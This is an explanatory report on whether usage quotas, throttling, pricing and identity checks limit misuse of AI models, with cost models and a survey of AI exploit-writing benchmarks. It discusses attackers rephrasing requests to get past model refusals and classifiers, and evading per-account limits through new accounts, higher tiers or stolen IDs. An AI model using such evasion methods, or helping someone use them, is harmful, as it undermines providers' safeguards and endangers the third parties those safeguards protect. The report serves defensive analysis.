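# Rate limits and attempt budgets as misuse safeguards once AI models rarely need retries

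## What are attempt limits, and which kinds of misuse do they address?

Attempt limits are controls that a company selling access to an AI model uses to restrict how much each customer can use it. Companies cap the number of requests, charge for each one and sometimes ask customers to prove who they are. These controls also give some protection against misuse, because someone who wants a model's help with a harmful task, such as breaking into a company's network, may need many tries before an output works. Anything that makes the next try slower, more expensive or riskier makes the task harder to finish. A cap of a thousand tries seriously hinders someone who needs ten thousand, but stronger models fail less often, and the cap does nothing to hinder someone who needs only one try.

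Here, an *attempt* is one complete try at a task by a model. It may be a single answer or an agent run, in which the model works on its own through many thousands of steps, issuing commands and reading the results. The *success rate per attempt* is the probability that one attempt at a given task produces a working result. A user's *attempt budget* is the number of attempts they can make before a quota, a ban or lack of money stops them.

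Attempt limits apply only to models that stay on the provider's computers. Customers reach these models through a chat application or an API, which lets their own software send requests, and the provider can count and refuse those requests. Some developers instead publish their models for download, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy on their own hardware can make as many attempts as the hardware allows.

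### The four controls

A *usage quota* caps total use over a period of hours, days or weeks. Most of Anthropic's paid Claude plans have one allowance that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly. Anthropic does not state either allowance as a number of attempts. Long conversations, some models and higher effort settings use up the allowances faster, so the same quota may cover many short questions or only a few agent runs.

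*Throttling* caps the rate of use, usually per minute. Under Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a business customer on the Start tier, the lowest of the standard tiers, can send the model Claude Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests a minute. Those requests may contain up to 500,000 tokens in total (the word fragments in which providers measure text), and the model may write up to 100,000 tokens in reply. The allowance refills continuously, and requests sent when it has run out return an error. Text stored from an earlier request does not count towards the input limit, which especially helps agents, because they reread their history at every step. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million, because 80% of the input is stored text.

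Quotas and throttling are both *rate limits*, which cap an account's requests or tokens over a given time. The length of that time matters a lot in practice. If an attempt is one answer of 1,000 tokens, the Start tier's throttle permits 100 attempts a minute, or 144,000 a day, which is hardly a restriction. But Anthropic also caps a Start customer's spending at $500 a month. At any price above about $3.50 per million tokens written, a customer working at the maximum rate would reach that cap within the first day. For short attempts, the monthly cap therefore limits the total number, while the throttle mostly affects how soon the customer reaches it.

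A *metered price* is a charge for each unit of use. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* describes how subscribers who have used up their quota can continue at metered, pay-as-you-go prices. Their attempt budget then depends on how much they are willing to spend.

An *identity check*, which banks and regulators call know-your-customer or KYC, verifies who a customer is before granting access. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists what customers must provide for products and models that require a check: an original, physical government ID and, on request, a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and someone who tries to verify several may have their access blocked. The check restricts the number of accounts, not the number of attempts. This supports rate limits because they apply per account, so a second account would bring a second allowance.

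Customers can often get looser limits by meeting other requirements. OpenAI raises a customer's rate limits automatically as its total purchases grow. Anthropic moves customers to higher tiers as they build a history of use, with a monthly spending cap of $1,000 on the next tier and $200,000 on the one above. It also drops the five-hour limit for verified accounts on its Ultra plan. These rules are sensible for ordinary businesses, but an attacker with money, patience and a plausible account history can use them to get a much larger attempt budget than the entry-level figures suggest.

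### Why providers introduced them

AI companies limit usage mostly to manage capacity and revenue. OpenAI says its rate limits protect against abuse, give all customers fair access, and control the total load on its machines. Its example of abuse is a malicious user who floods the API with requests to overload it, which threatens the service rather than a third party whom the model helps to harm. Anthropic says its limits help prevent misuse, as well as fraud and accidental overspending, and distribute resources fairly. It starts some new customers on lower limits partly to prevent fraud and abuse. An older version of its subscriber guidance, *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage*, attributed extra weekly and monthly caps to capacity and fair access alone. Metered prices need no safety explanation, since they are how the companies earn money.

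Identity checks have a different history. OpenAI announced one in April 2025 to reduce unsafe use, Singh reported in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*. A year later, Anthropic introduced checks for certain uses of Claude. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* quoted the company's reasons, which were to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations.

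How a limit was chosen affects how much protection to expect from it. Anthropic says it designs its limits to have little effect on common patterns of customer use. A limit chosen that way is based on what paying businesses need, not on how many tries a harmful task takes. It may be lower than the number of tries needed with one model and far higher with the next.

### Two different searches

An attacker can fail because the provider's safeguards block the request or because the model attempts the task and gets it wrong. After a block, the attacker may begin a *safeguard search*, trying different requests to find one that the safeguards let through. If the model attempts the task but often fails, the attacker may repeat it until it succeeds, which is a *capability search*.

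Suppose a woman who has lost her key calls a locksmith, who will not touch the lock until she proves that she lives there. She offers him a library card, then a letter, then a bill with her address on it. Her search for proof he will accept corresponds to the safeguard search. The lock itself jams for good after five failed tries. An apprentice who succeeds once in fifty tries has about a 10 per cent chance of opening it before it jams. A master who succeeds nine times in ten will jam such a lock about once in a hundred thousand jobs. The five-try limit therefore usually stops the apprentice but almost never stops the master, though both require the same proof of address.

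A stronger model needs fewer attempts to complete a task, but this does not by itself reduce the number of attempts a user needs to get past its safeguards. That number varies widely with the safeguards the provider uses, which include training the model to refuse harmful requests and *classifiers*, separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, calls safeguards often brittle and notes that models trained to refuse will often comply once someone rephrases the request. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by an industry body of leading AI developers, cites a set of classifiers from Anthropic that withstood thousands of hours of attack by human testers looking for a general way past them. The Forum's members also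 apply stricter safeguards once a model shows dangerous abilities, so a new model's safeguards may take more attempts to get past even though the model needs fewer attempts to complete a task.

The two searches also look different to the provider. During a safeguard search, blocked requests pile up on the attacker's account. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists monitoring for this pattern, meaning repeated probing for sensitive information or repeated efforts to get around filters, and a ban can end the attempts long before any quota runs out. A capability search may involve no blocked requests. Much work in security and biology has both harmless and harmful uses, so a user who repeatedly asks for help with a hard but permitted task looks like any other customer with a hard task. Only quotas, throttling and prices limit that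 user, and they become less effective as the model improves and the task takes fewer attempts.

### One success or many

Whether this loss matters depends on the harm. Some harms require only one success. Someone who has one working method of attack on a particular hospital's network, or one correct answer to the question that was holding up a weapons project, can do the damage without further help from the provider. Other harms grow with the number of successes. Spam, fraudulent messages and fake social media comments do little damage individually, so the people who produce them need thousands.

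With a budget of 1,000 attempts, a spammer gets about 100 usable messages from a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time and 1,000 from a model that always succeeds. The spammer can't get more than 1,000 however good the model becomes, because a cap on attempts also caps successes. An attacker who needs only one success gets it after about ten attempts with the first model and on the first attempt with the second, so the budget makes no difference to that attacker in either case.

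OpenAI's advice to businesses that build products on its models fits the first of these cases. To protect against "automated and high-volume misuse", it recommends limiting how much each user can do per day, week or month, and enforcing the limit with a hard stop or a manual review. It also suggests reserving bulk processing and automated social media posting for trusted customers.

Many real cases fall in between. NIST's examples of misuse include non-consensual intimate imagery, where one picture is enough to harm someone and a thousand pictures can harm a thousand people. NIST also points out that harm to public safety often requires a chain of tasks, only some of which a model can help with. The attacker then needs a success at each of several steps and may need repeated attempts at each one. An attempt limit therefore has more attempts to restrict than if the attacker needed only one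 success overall, though this advantage shrinks as the success rate at each step approaches 100%.

### What official guidance says about them

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It is the guidance that names attempt limits most directly. CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action*, a copy of MITRE's data kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, defines one defence as limiting "the total number and rate of queries a user can perform". MITRE recommends it mainly against attacks on the model or the company that runs it: copying a model by collecting its answers, recovering its training data, refining an input until it fools the system, and overloading the service. MITRE says that fewer queries slow attackers down or leave them with less information, which is a modest and plausible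 benefit. Refining an input is close to a safeguard search, but the attacks MITRE lists do not include the capability search, in which a willing model keeps failing at a harmful job.

Some attacks in the catalogue are purely volume harms. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* describes an adversary who sends huge numbers of ordinary requests to swamp a system and run up its owner's costs. No single request does any damage, so a cap on requests addresses the harm itself, and this remains true as models improve.

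The NIST draft, which the US AI Safety Institute wrote in January 2025, covers misuse involving weapons, cyberattacks and abusive imagery. Its table of example mitigations has six groups, ranging from changes in training to abandoning a model, and includes neither rate limits nor identity checks. The closest entries are restricting users caught misusing the model or trying to get around its safeguards, and giving only lower-risk users access to the riskiest capabilities. NIST presents the table as a partial list, so the absence of attempt limits doesn't mean that NIST rejects them. But the draft also advises developers to gather evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, and a quota that a company set for commercial reasons does not come with such evidence.

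In *Frontier Mitigations*, the Frontier Model Forum has a section on access control. It covers verifying users, giving different groups different levels of access, and making it hard for a malicious user to open several accounts, chiefly where a developer offers trusted customers a version with fewer safeguards. The section lists rate limits alongside restricted network access as ways to reduce the damage an AI agent can do if it goes wrong, not as a way to wear down a human attacker. The Forum's biology taxonomy uses "throttling" to mean that the provider secretly slows the model or degrades its answers after detecting harmful use. The Forum labels both this and identity checks as experimental. It says identity checks create accountability and may deter people, but warns that stolen documents can defeat them.

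*Frontier Mitigations* comes closer to treating rate limits as a safeguard when it discusses testing. The Forum says that rate limits can affect what testers find when they attack a model's safeguards, and that many developers therefore give testers at least as much access as they expect a real adversary to have, including higher rate limits. This precaution makes sense only if ordinary limits slow attackers down.

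## How does a limit on attempts raise an attacker's cost?

When a model often fails at a harmful task, the attacker pays for the failed attempts as well as the successful one. A limit on attempts per account raises that cost because the attacker has to open new accounts to keep going. The increase depends mostly on the success rate per attempt and can be calculated with simple probability.

### Attempts, accounts and money

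Call the success rate per attempt p, and assume for now that attempts are independent, so a failure does not change the odds of the next attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one of the k succeeds, which researchers call *pass@k*, is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to get the first success. The attacker always makes a first attempt, makes a second with probability 1 − p, a third with probability (1 − p)^2, and so on, and these probabilities add up to 1/p. A task at which the model succeeds once in 200 tries therefore takes 200 attempts on average.

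Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, used this result to compare what AI models cost ordinary users. They divided the average price of an attempt by the success rate, which gives the expected price of one correct answer. An attacker has two further costs. Someone has to check whether each output works, which adds a cost v to the price c of the attempt. The attacker also uses up accounts. If an account allows B attempts, it yields a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^B, so the attacker needs 1/(1 − (1 − p)^B) accounts on average. If each account costs a to obtain, the average cost of the whole search is:

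expected cost = (c + v)/p + a/(1 − (1 − p)^B)

A weak model might succeed once in 200 attempts (p = 0.005). Suppose each attempt costs $20, checking is free, and a new account costs $100 and allows ten attempts. The attacker needs 200 attempts on average, which cost $4,000. Each account has a 4.9% chance of producing a success, so the attacker also needs about 20 accounts, which cost another $2,000. The total is about $6,000, and roughly a third of it comes from the quota.

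These numbers are invented, but the price and the success rate are realistic for one kind of task. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand agent runs that looked for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD, or about $20 a run. In a separate test, the company's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) in several hundred attempts. The OpenBSD run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have picked out that run in advance, so an attacker has to pay for the whole search.

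An attacker's actual cost could also be far from the average, depending on luck. Half the attackers in the example would succeed within 139 attempts, which would cost about $4,200. One in twenty would still have failed after 600 attempts, which would take 60 accounts and cost $18,000. An attacker with only $3,000 could buy ten accounts and make 100 attempts, with a 39% chance of success.

The table shows what happens in the same example when the provider changes the quota.

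| Attempts per account | Accounts needed on average | Cost of accounts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | $20,000 | $24,000 |
| 10 | 20 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| 100 | 2.5 | $250 | $4,250 |
| 1,000 | 1 | $100 | $4,100 |

When B is much smaller than 1/p, the cost of accounts adds about a/B to each attempt, which is $10 in the original example. If B is several times larger than 1/p, one account is nearly always enough, so the quota adds almost nothing. A quota of 100 attempts raises the attacker's cost by only about 4% here.

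In the formula, B is a lifetime total, but many real quotas refill. If the ten attempts were a weekly allowance, a patient attacker could keep one account and wait about 20 weeks instead of buying 20 accounts. The quota would then delay the attacker and give the provider those weeks to notice and ban the account.

The price of an attacker's cheapest alternative also limits the cost that any one provider can impose. Erol and colleagues compare each model with the cheapest alternative, including a human expert, and an attacker can do the same. If someone else will do the job for $5,000, a provider that tightens its quota until the search costs $24,000 raises the attacker's cost only to $5,000.

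### The cost of checking a result

A high pass@k means that at least one of the k attempts probably works. The attacker still has to find it, and how hard that is varies greatly between fields.

In software, a computer can often check the result of an attempt for almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory-safety bugs, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch, partly because these are easy to verify. A standard tool, AddressSanitizer, detects the error when the program runs, so a bug the model imagined fails the test at once. When Anthropic sent 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6 to the makers of Firefox, all 112 were real. With the checking cost v this close to zero, only the price and the quota discourage another try.

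Judging how serious a bug is takes more work. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes 27 findings, 14 of which had severity ratings that did not match, nearly always because they were too high. Anthropic's own contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. But judging severity matters more to a defender with a long queue of bugs to fix than to an attacker, who can run an exploit on a test machine and see whether it takes control.

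Few other fields have such a convenient test. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, list the exceptions as code with a test suite, proofs with a proof checker and numerical answers with an answer key. Elsewhere, a user who makes many attempts has to choose among the answers, commonly by taking the one the model gives most often. Bay and Yearick analysed a small model's 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. At least one answer was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%, and that share hardly rose after about 64 attempts. An attacker who can't test outputs therefore gets much less from retries than pass@k suggests.

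Biological protocols are expensive to test. A protocol can look right on paper and still fail, and the conclusive test is to carry it out in a laboratory, which takes equipment, materials, skill and time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which novices attempted a sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Only 4 of the 77 who could use a large language model (LLM) finished it, against 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. With so few finishers, the trial can't rule out that access to an LLM more than doubled the completion rate. Among participants who stayed to the end, the LLM group did better at one step, cell culture, where 80% succeeded, against 63% of the internet-only group.

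Novices gained far more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to LLMs raised their accuracy on biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that better answers do not remove the difficulty of laboratory work.

If each check in the earlier example costs $2,000 in laboratory time and materials, the 200 attempts cost $404,000 instead of $4,000. The accounts still cost $2,000, so the quota's share of the attacker's cost falls from a third to half of one per cent. If each check also takes a week, 200 checks in a row take almost four years. Cheap retries therefore help someone writing exploits much more than someone developing a biological protocol, and a quota matters much more against the exploit writer. An expert who can reject most bad protocols by reading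 them would narrow the gap, since only the plausible ones would need a laboratory test.

### When some tasks are harder than others

The example so far assumes that every target is equally hard for the model. If the model instead succeeds on 5% of attempts against one target in ten and never against the other nine, its average success rate is still 0.5%. But the chance that at least one of 200 attempts at a randomly chosen target succeeds falls from 63% to 10%, because more attempts don't help against nine targets in ten.

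The average of 200 attempts and $6,000 applies only to an attacker who will accept any victim and tries a new one each time. For an attacker who wants one particular victim, the search takes about 20 attempts, two or three accounts and about $650 if that victim is among the vulnerable tenth, and no amount of money is enough if not.

Published test results often combine many tasks into one total. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could write exploits for 50 known Firefox vulnerabilities, with five attempts at each, and it succeeded in 181 of the 250 trials. That total could come from a model that succeeded about 72% of the time on every vulnerability, or from one that always succeeded on 36 of them and almost never on the other 14. A developer needs the results for each task separately to know what a quota protects.

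Tasks vary in difficulty, so pass@k for a set of tasks is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the set, where p is a task's success rate per attempt. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most tasks whose success rate is well above 1/k, and most of those left have lower success rates. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(α − 1), the share of tasks still unsolved falls as a power law, in proportion to k^(−α). A small α means that many tasks are nearly impossible.

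Under a power law, the share of unsolved tasks falls much more slowly than the chance of failure on a single task. If each attempt at a single task has a fixed success probability p of 0.005, every 138 further attempts halve the chance that the search is still unsuccessful. Under a power law with exponent α, the attacker needs 2^(1/α) times as many attempts to halve the share of unsolved tasks. Meir and colleagues measured an α of 0.34 for a small model on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, so each halving took nearly eight times as many attempts. If 100 attempts left 20% of the tasks unsolved, it would take about 770 to reach 10% and about 5,900 to reach 5%.

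When α is below 1, the average number of attempts needed for a randomly chosen task is infinite, because the nearly impossible tasks dominate the average, so it is sensible not to persist with any one task. Meir and colleagues propose trying each task once, then repeatedly going through the unsolved ones in the same way. They prove that no other way of distributing independent attempts solves more tasks on average for the same budget. On a set of real software issues, a coding agent that worked this way made 17 to 36 times fewer attempts than one that persisted with each issue, and solved as many. Their aim was to save computing, but an attacker who would accept any of a hundred companies as a target can use a limited budget in the same way.

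Variation in difficulty also explains why repeated attempts usually help an attacker less than the simple formula implies. Bay and Yearick prove that, for a given average success rate, 1 − (1 − p)^k is an upper limit, which correlated attempts never reach. If attempts always succeed or fail together, a hundred attempts are no more likely to produce a success than one. In the example with two types of target, each failure is evidence that the attacker has picked a hard one. After 50 failures, the chance that the target is vulnerable falls from 10% to less than 1%.

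For a single task, though, attempts may be close to independent. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions in which the small model answered the same maths problems. Nearly all the correlation came from differences between problems, and the correlation between attempts at the same problem was only about 0.0007. Long agent runs may behave differently. An attacker can also learn from failures, for example by repairing an exploit that nearly worked. The success rate then rises during the search, and 1/p overstates the number of attempts needed.

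Better models succeed more often on the first try and also gain more from each retry. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, on programming problems. The results followed a power law in k, with a steeper curve for models trained with more computing power. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, derives a similar pattern from a simplified mathematical model, in which more training data steepens the curve until the tasks' inherent difficulty sets a limit. If harmful tasks behave similarly, keeping the same quota for a stronger model helps an attacker more than the improvement in first-try success would suggest.

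### The comparison with password guessing

Login systems use attempt limits against a similar kind of search. Here p is the chance that a guess is correct, and B is the number of wrong guesses the system allows. NIST's current rules for US government systems, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, generally allow no more than 100 consecutive failed attempts with one login method on one account, after which the system must disable that method. NIST chose 100 as a compromise between the chance of a correct guess and the trouble of restoring access for people who lock themselves out. In NIST's example, 100 guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

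The limit works because a single guess at the code has only a one in a million chance. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* says more generally that a password must be complex enough that a reasonable number of attempts still has a low probability of success. NIST therefore requires systems to reject common passwords, and advises making the list of banned passwords long enough to cover those that an attacker would probably guess before reaching the limit. These rules make guessing hard enough for the limit to work. An AI company has no equivalent way to make a hospital's network harder to break into, although it can refuse to help.

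*Passlab* (2020) describes a tool that takes the probability of a successful guess a security team will tolerate and calculates the largest number of attempts that stays below it. For the weak model (p = 0.005), the same calculation gives a limit of ten attempts per account if the provider tolerates a 5% chance of success, and two if it tolerates 1%. Once p is above the tolerated probability, the provider can't allow even one attempt.

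Passwords that people choose themselves are much easier to guess than random codes, because so many people choose the same ones. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) warns that an attacker is still likely to succeed within a few guesses, however strict the throttling. Stricter limits can also block legitimate users, and the same paper cites a finding that a limit of three wrong passwords unfairly locked out 31% of users.

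A lockout system can do better than only counting guesses. *DALock* (Blocki and Zhang, 2020) simulated a system that also considers how popular each guessed password is, since an honest typing error rarely looks like an attacker's guess. In one simulation, the system cut the attacker's success rate to 0.05%, from 1% under a ten-guess limit. It also locked out only 0.08% of users who were not under attack, compared with 4% under a three-guess limit.

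A login limit is much harder to evade than an AI company's quota because it counts wrong guesses against the victim's account, whoever makes them. An AI company counts attempts by the attacker's own account, so the attacker can start again from zero by opening a new one. The company also usually can't tell which attempts have failed, so it has to limit successful and unsuccessful use alike.

Neither kind of limit applies once attackers can make attempts on hardware they control. *Pushing on String*, an article on password policy, estimates that an attacker can make at most about a million guesses through the login page, but at least 100 trillion on private hardware after stealing the file of scrambled passwords. Someone who has downloaded an AI model is in much the same position as the attacker with the stolen file.

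A login limit also protects accounts less when attackers get better at guessing. Zou, An and Wang, in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (2025), trained language models to guess passwords from users' personal information. Within 100 guesses, the models found the passwords of 13% to 32% of ordinary users. Li and Wang, in *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (2026), guessed each user's password from one that the user had on another site. When the two passwords differed, 100 guesses were enough to find the passwords of 25% of ordinary users and 10% of security-conscious ones. Against a random six-digit code, 100 guesses would succeed 0.01% of the time.

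## How many attempts do harmful tasks take, and how fast is the number falling?

The best measurements come from cybersecurity, where a computer can easily check whether an attempt worked, so researchers can run hundreds of attempts. On one test of writing exploits, the average number of attempts per success fell from about 125 to almost exactly one over roughly six months in 2026. Finding and exploiting flaws that nobody has pointed out is much harder, and even recent models fail at it many times for each success.

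### The Firefox 147 test

Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found several flaws in Firefox 147, and Mozilla fixed them in version 148. In the tests by Carlini and colleagues mentioned in the previous section, Opus 4.6 produced only two working exploits for these flaws, while Claude Mythos Preview produced 181.

The system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report Anthropic published with the model, describes the conditions behind the 181. Anthropic ran the 250 trials in groups of five, each group starting from a different category of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered. The model worked with a copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs sent by websites. It had to pick a promising crash and turn it into an exploit that could read a secret and copy it to another folder, which a website's program should never be able to do. A full exploit scored 1, partial control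 scored 0.5 and no progress scored 0.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 trials, or 72.4%, which matches the rate in *Firefox 147*, a third-party page that lists the values from Anthropic's charts. The page lists a rate of 0.8% for Opus 4.6, or two in 250. Anthropic counted every trial separately, so these are success rates per attempt, not the best of five. On average, Opus 4.6 needed 125 attempts per exploit and Mythos Preview needed 1.4. With a quota of ten attempts, a user of Opus 4.6 would have had an 8% chance of success, while a user of Mythos Preview had a 72% chance on the first attempt.

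The test is easier than attacking someone's browser because Anthropic left out the sandbox and several other defences that a real attacker would also have to defeat. The sandbox confines a website's program even after the program has taken over the browser's engine. Carlini and colleagues describe one case in which Mythos Preview combined four flaws to break out of a browser completely, but they give no success rate for such attacks.

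Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws, whichever category of crash the model had started from, so the total does not mean that Mythos Preview could exploit most of what Opus 4.6 had found. When Anthropic removed the crashes from those two flaws and reran the test, Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of trials, but its rate of full exploits fell to 4.4%, or about one in 23 attempts.

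Removing two flaws therefore raised the number of attempts needed for a full exploit about 16-fold. A software company that fixes its most exploitable flaws first can make attackers need many of the retries that a better model had made unnecessary, at least until the next model is released.

Later models have nearly reached the maximum score on the original version of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of the 250 trials, Mythos 5 in 221 and Mythos 5.1 in 245. Mythos 5.1's 98% success rate works out to an average of 1.02 attempts per exploit. The minimum is one, so this test can no longer show much improvement. Anthropic did not report these models' results on the version without the two easiest flaws, which would have been more informative.

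### When a score is the best of several attempts

Other tests use more flaws and more kinds of software, but their methods of counting attempts differ. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran Mythos Preview on three of these tests in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*.

The first, ExploitBench, comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. It uses 41 since-fixed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has 300 turns to build an exploit. Each model gets three trials under each of two variants, and in one of them the test software encourages the model to continue if it stops early. Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model run on the standard test software fully exploited any.

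This result counts a flaw as a success if at least one of its six trials succeeded, so Mythos Preview's success rate per attempt could have been anywhere from 9% (21 successes in 246 trials) to 51% (126 in 246). An attacker would need about 12 attempts on average at the lower rate and two at the higher rate.

In September, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 five times on each flaw under each variant and reported full exploits in 222 of the 410 runs (54%). This success rate per attempt is not directly comparable to Mythos Preview's 51%, which is the share of flaws that model solved at least once (21 of 41). Putting both figures on the same chart could hide a large improvement.

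ExploitGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, and several other institutions, is much larger. The version that Cheng and colleagues used has 898 flaws from open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model has two hours to exploit each flaw, with some security protections switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases (17%) and Opus 4.6 in 15 (1.7%). Cheng and colleagues mention no repeat trials, so these appear to be single-attempt success rates.

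The models often got in through a different flaw from the one they were given. The strict count excludes these cases because researchers want to measure a particular skill, but an attacker doesn't care which flaw lets them in. With these cases included, Mythos Preview succeeded 226 times and Opus 4.6 succeeded 36 times. An attacker who tried a new flaw each time would then need about 25 attempts per success with Opus 4.6 and about four with Mythos Preview. The improvement is about sixfold, compared with tenfold by the strict count.

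SCONE-bench tests whether AI models can steal money from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold funds and pay them out automatically. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited, choosing only exploits reported after the models' training data ended so that no model could remember the answer. Working in a simulation, the model has to find each contract's flaw and exploit it. The score is the best of eight attempts. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts, taking a simulated $35 million.

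A model can get a perfect score on the best of eight attempts without being reliable. If it succeeded in only 30% of its attempts at each contract, it would still have about an even chance of exploiting all 12. Cheng and colleagues also report that simulated takings have doubled about every 0.7 months in Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5. But takings can grow because a model succeeds more often or because it steals more each time, so the trend does not show how fast the number of attempts needed is falling.

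In all these tests, one attempt can contain many failures that the model notices and corrects. In ExploitBench, for example, Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.80 of the 16 steps towards a full exploit when left alone, and 12.61 when the software urged it to keep trying. Some of the retries that users once had to make now happen within a single attempt, so they count towards a token budget but not towards a quota on attempts.

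### Known flaws and unknown ones

ExploitGym, ExploitBench and the Firefox test all give the model a flaw to exploit. This corresponds to an attacker using a known bug, typically on computers whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to attacks of this kind. If no known bug works, the attacker has to find a new one first, which takes many more attempts.

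Carlini and colleagues tested whether Mythos Preview could exploit known and new bugs in the Linux kernel. They gave it a list of 100 known bugs from 2024 and 2025, and it selected 40 that looked exploitable. It then tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and more than half of these attempts succeeded. They also ran several thousand scans for new bugs. Mythos Preview found many that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them that way. Comparing these results exaggerates the difference between known and new bugs, because breaking in over a network is harder than gaining extra privileges from an account on the machine. Mythos Preview did exploit new bugs to gain extra privileges from an account, often by combining two or more bugs.

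The most serious result from the search of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash the machine remotely. The run that found it cost under $50. But as the previous section explained, an attacker would have had to pay for all thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000.

Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview rank the program's files by how likely each was to contain a bug, then started each run on a different file, beginning with the most likely. To pay only for the successful run, a buyer would have needed to know which file to choose, and working that out is a large part of finding the bug. If the bug was in one of a thousand files and the buyer checked them in random order, reaching it would take about 500 runs on average and cost $10,000. A good ranking would shorten the search, but only if a run on the right file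 reliably found the bug.

The $20,000 isn't a reliable estimate of the cost either. One success in a thousand independent runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 180 to one in 40,000. At $20 a run, the average cost of finding a comparable bug could be anywhere from $3,600 to $800,000. An attacker with lower standards would pay less per finding, because the same thousand runs produced several dozen other findings, at some hundreds of dollars each. Several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also produced several bugs, but Carlini and colleagues thought the one they describe in detail would be hard to exploit.

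The low figure becomes realistic once someone else has found the flaw. Carlini and colleagues call a published patch "a roadmap to the bug" because it shows an attacker which code was wrong. Until users install the patch, an attacker can therefore exploit the flaw in few attempts, so a quota gives those users little protection.

Anthropic has also measured the whole task, from finding a new bug to taking full control of a program. In the April version, each model had one run at each of about 7,000 places where open-source programs accept outside data. Opus 4.6 never gained full control, while Mythos Preview gained it on ten targets, or about one in 700. In September, Mythos 5.1 gained full control of 17 targets out of about 830, or about one in 49. Part of that improvement probably comes from the choice of targets, because the September set included only places where testers already knew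 of an input that crashed the program.

Even so, Mythos 5.1's success rate in September depended heavily on the task. It succeeded in 98% of attempts when it had the Firefox crashes to start from, but in 2% when it had to find its own bug and take full control. Finding some kind of bug was the easier part, since it caused at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, about the same as Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

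### Results from late 2026

In November, OpenAI published *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which describes a much larger search for new bugs. An automated system ran a then-unreleased cybersecurity model on the Linux kernel and produced exploits for 948 distinct flaws. Each exploit lets a user with an ordinary account take full control of the machine, which is the easier kind of Linux attack.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that AI agents first selected about 7% of the kernel's code as worth examining. A second group of agents identified 2,308 possible bugs in 12 hours, and a third reproduced 1,724 of them. Other agents then wrote 1,169 working exploits for the most promising of these, though many used the same flaws. The run cost $1,213,430, or $1,279 for each of the 948 root exploits.

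That $1,279 includes the cost of all the failures, so it is comparable to OpenBSD's $20,000 rather than its $50. It also includes a patch for every flaw, which an attacker would not need. But some of the flaws were already known. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* puts the number of new ones at 588, which raises the cost to about $2,060 per new flaw.

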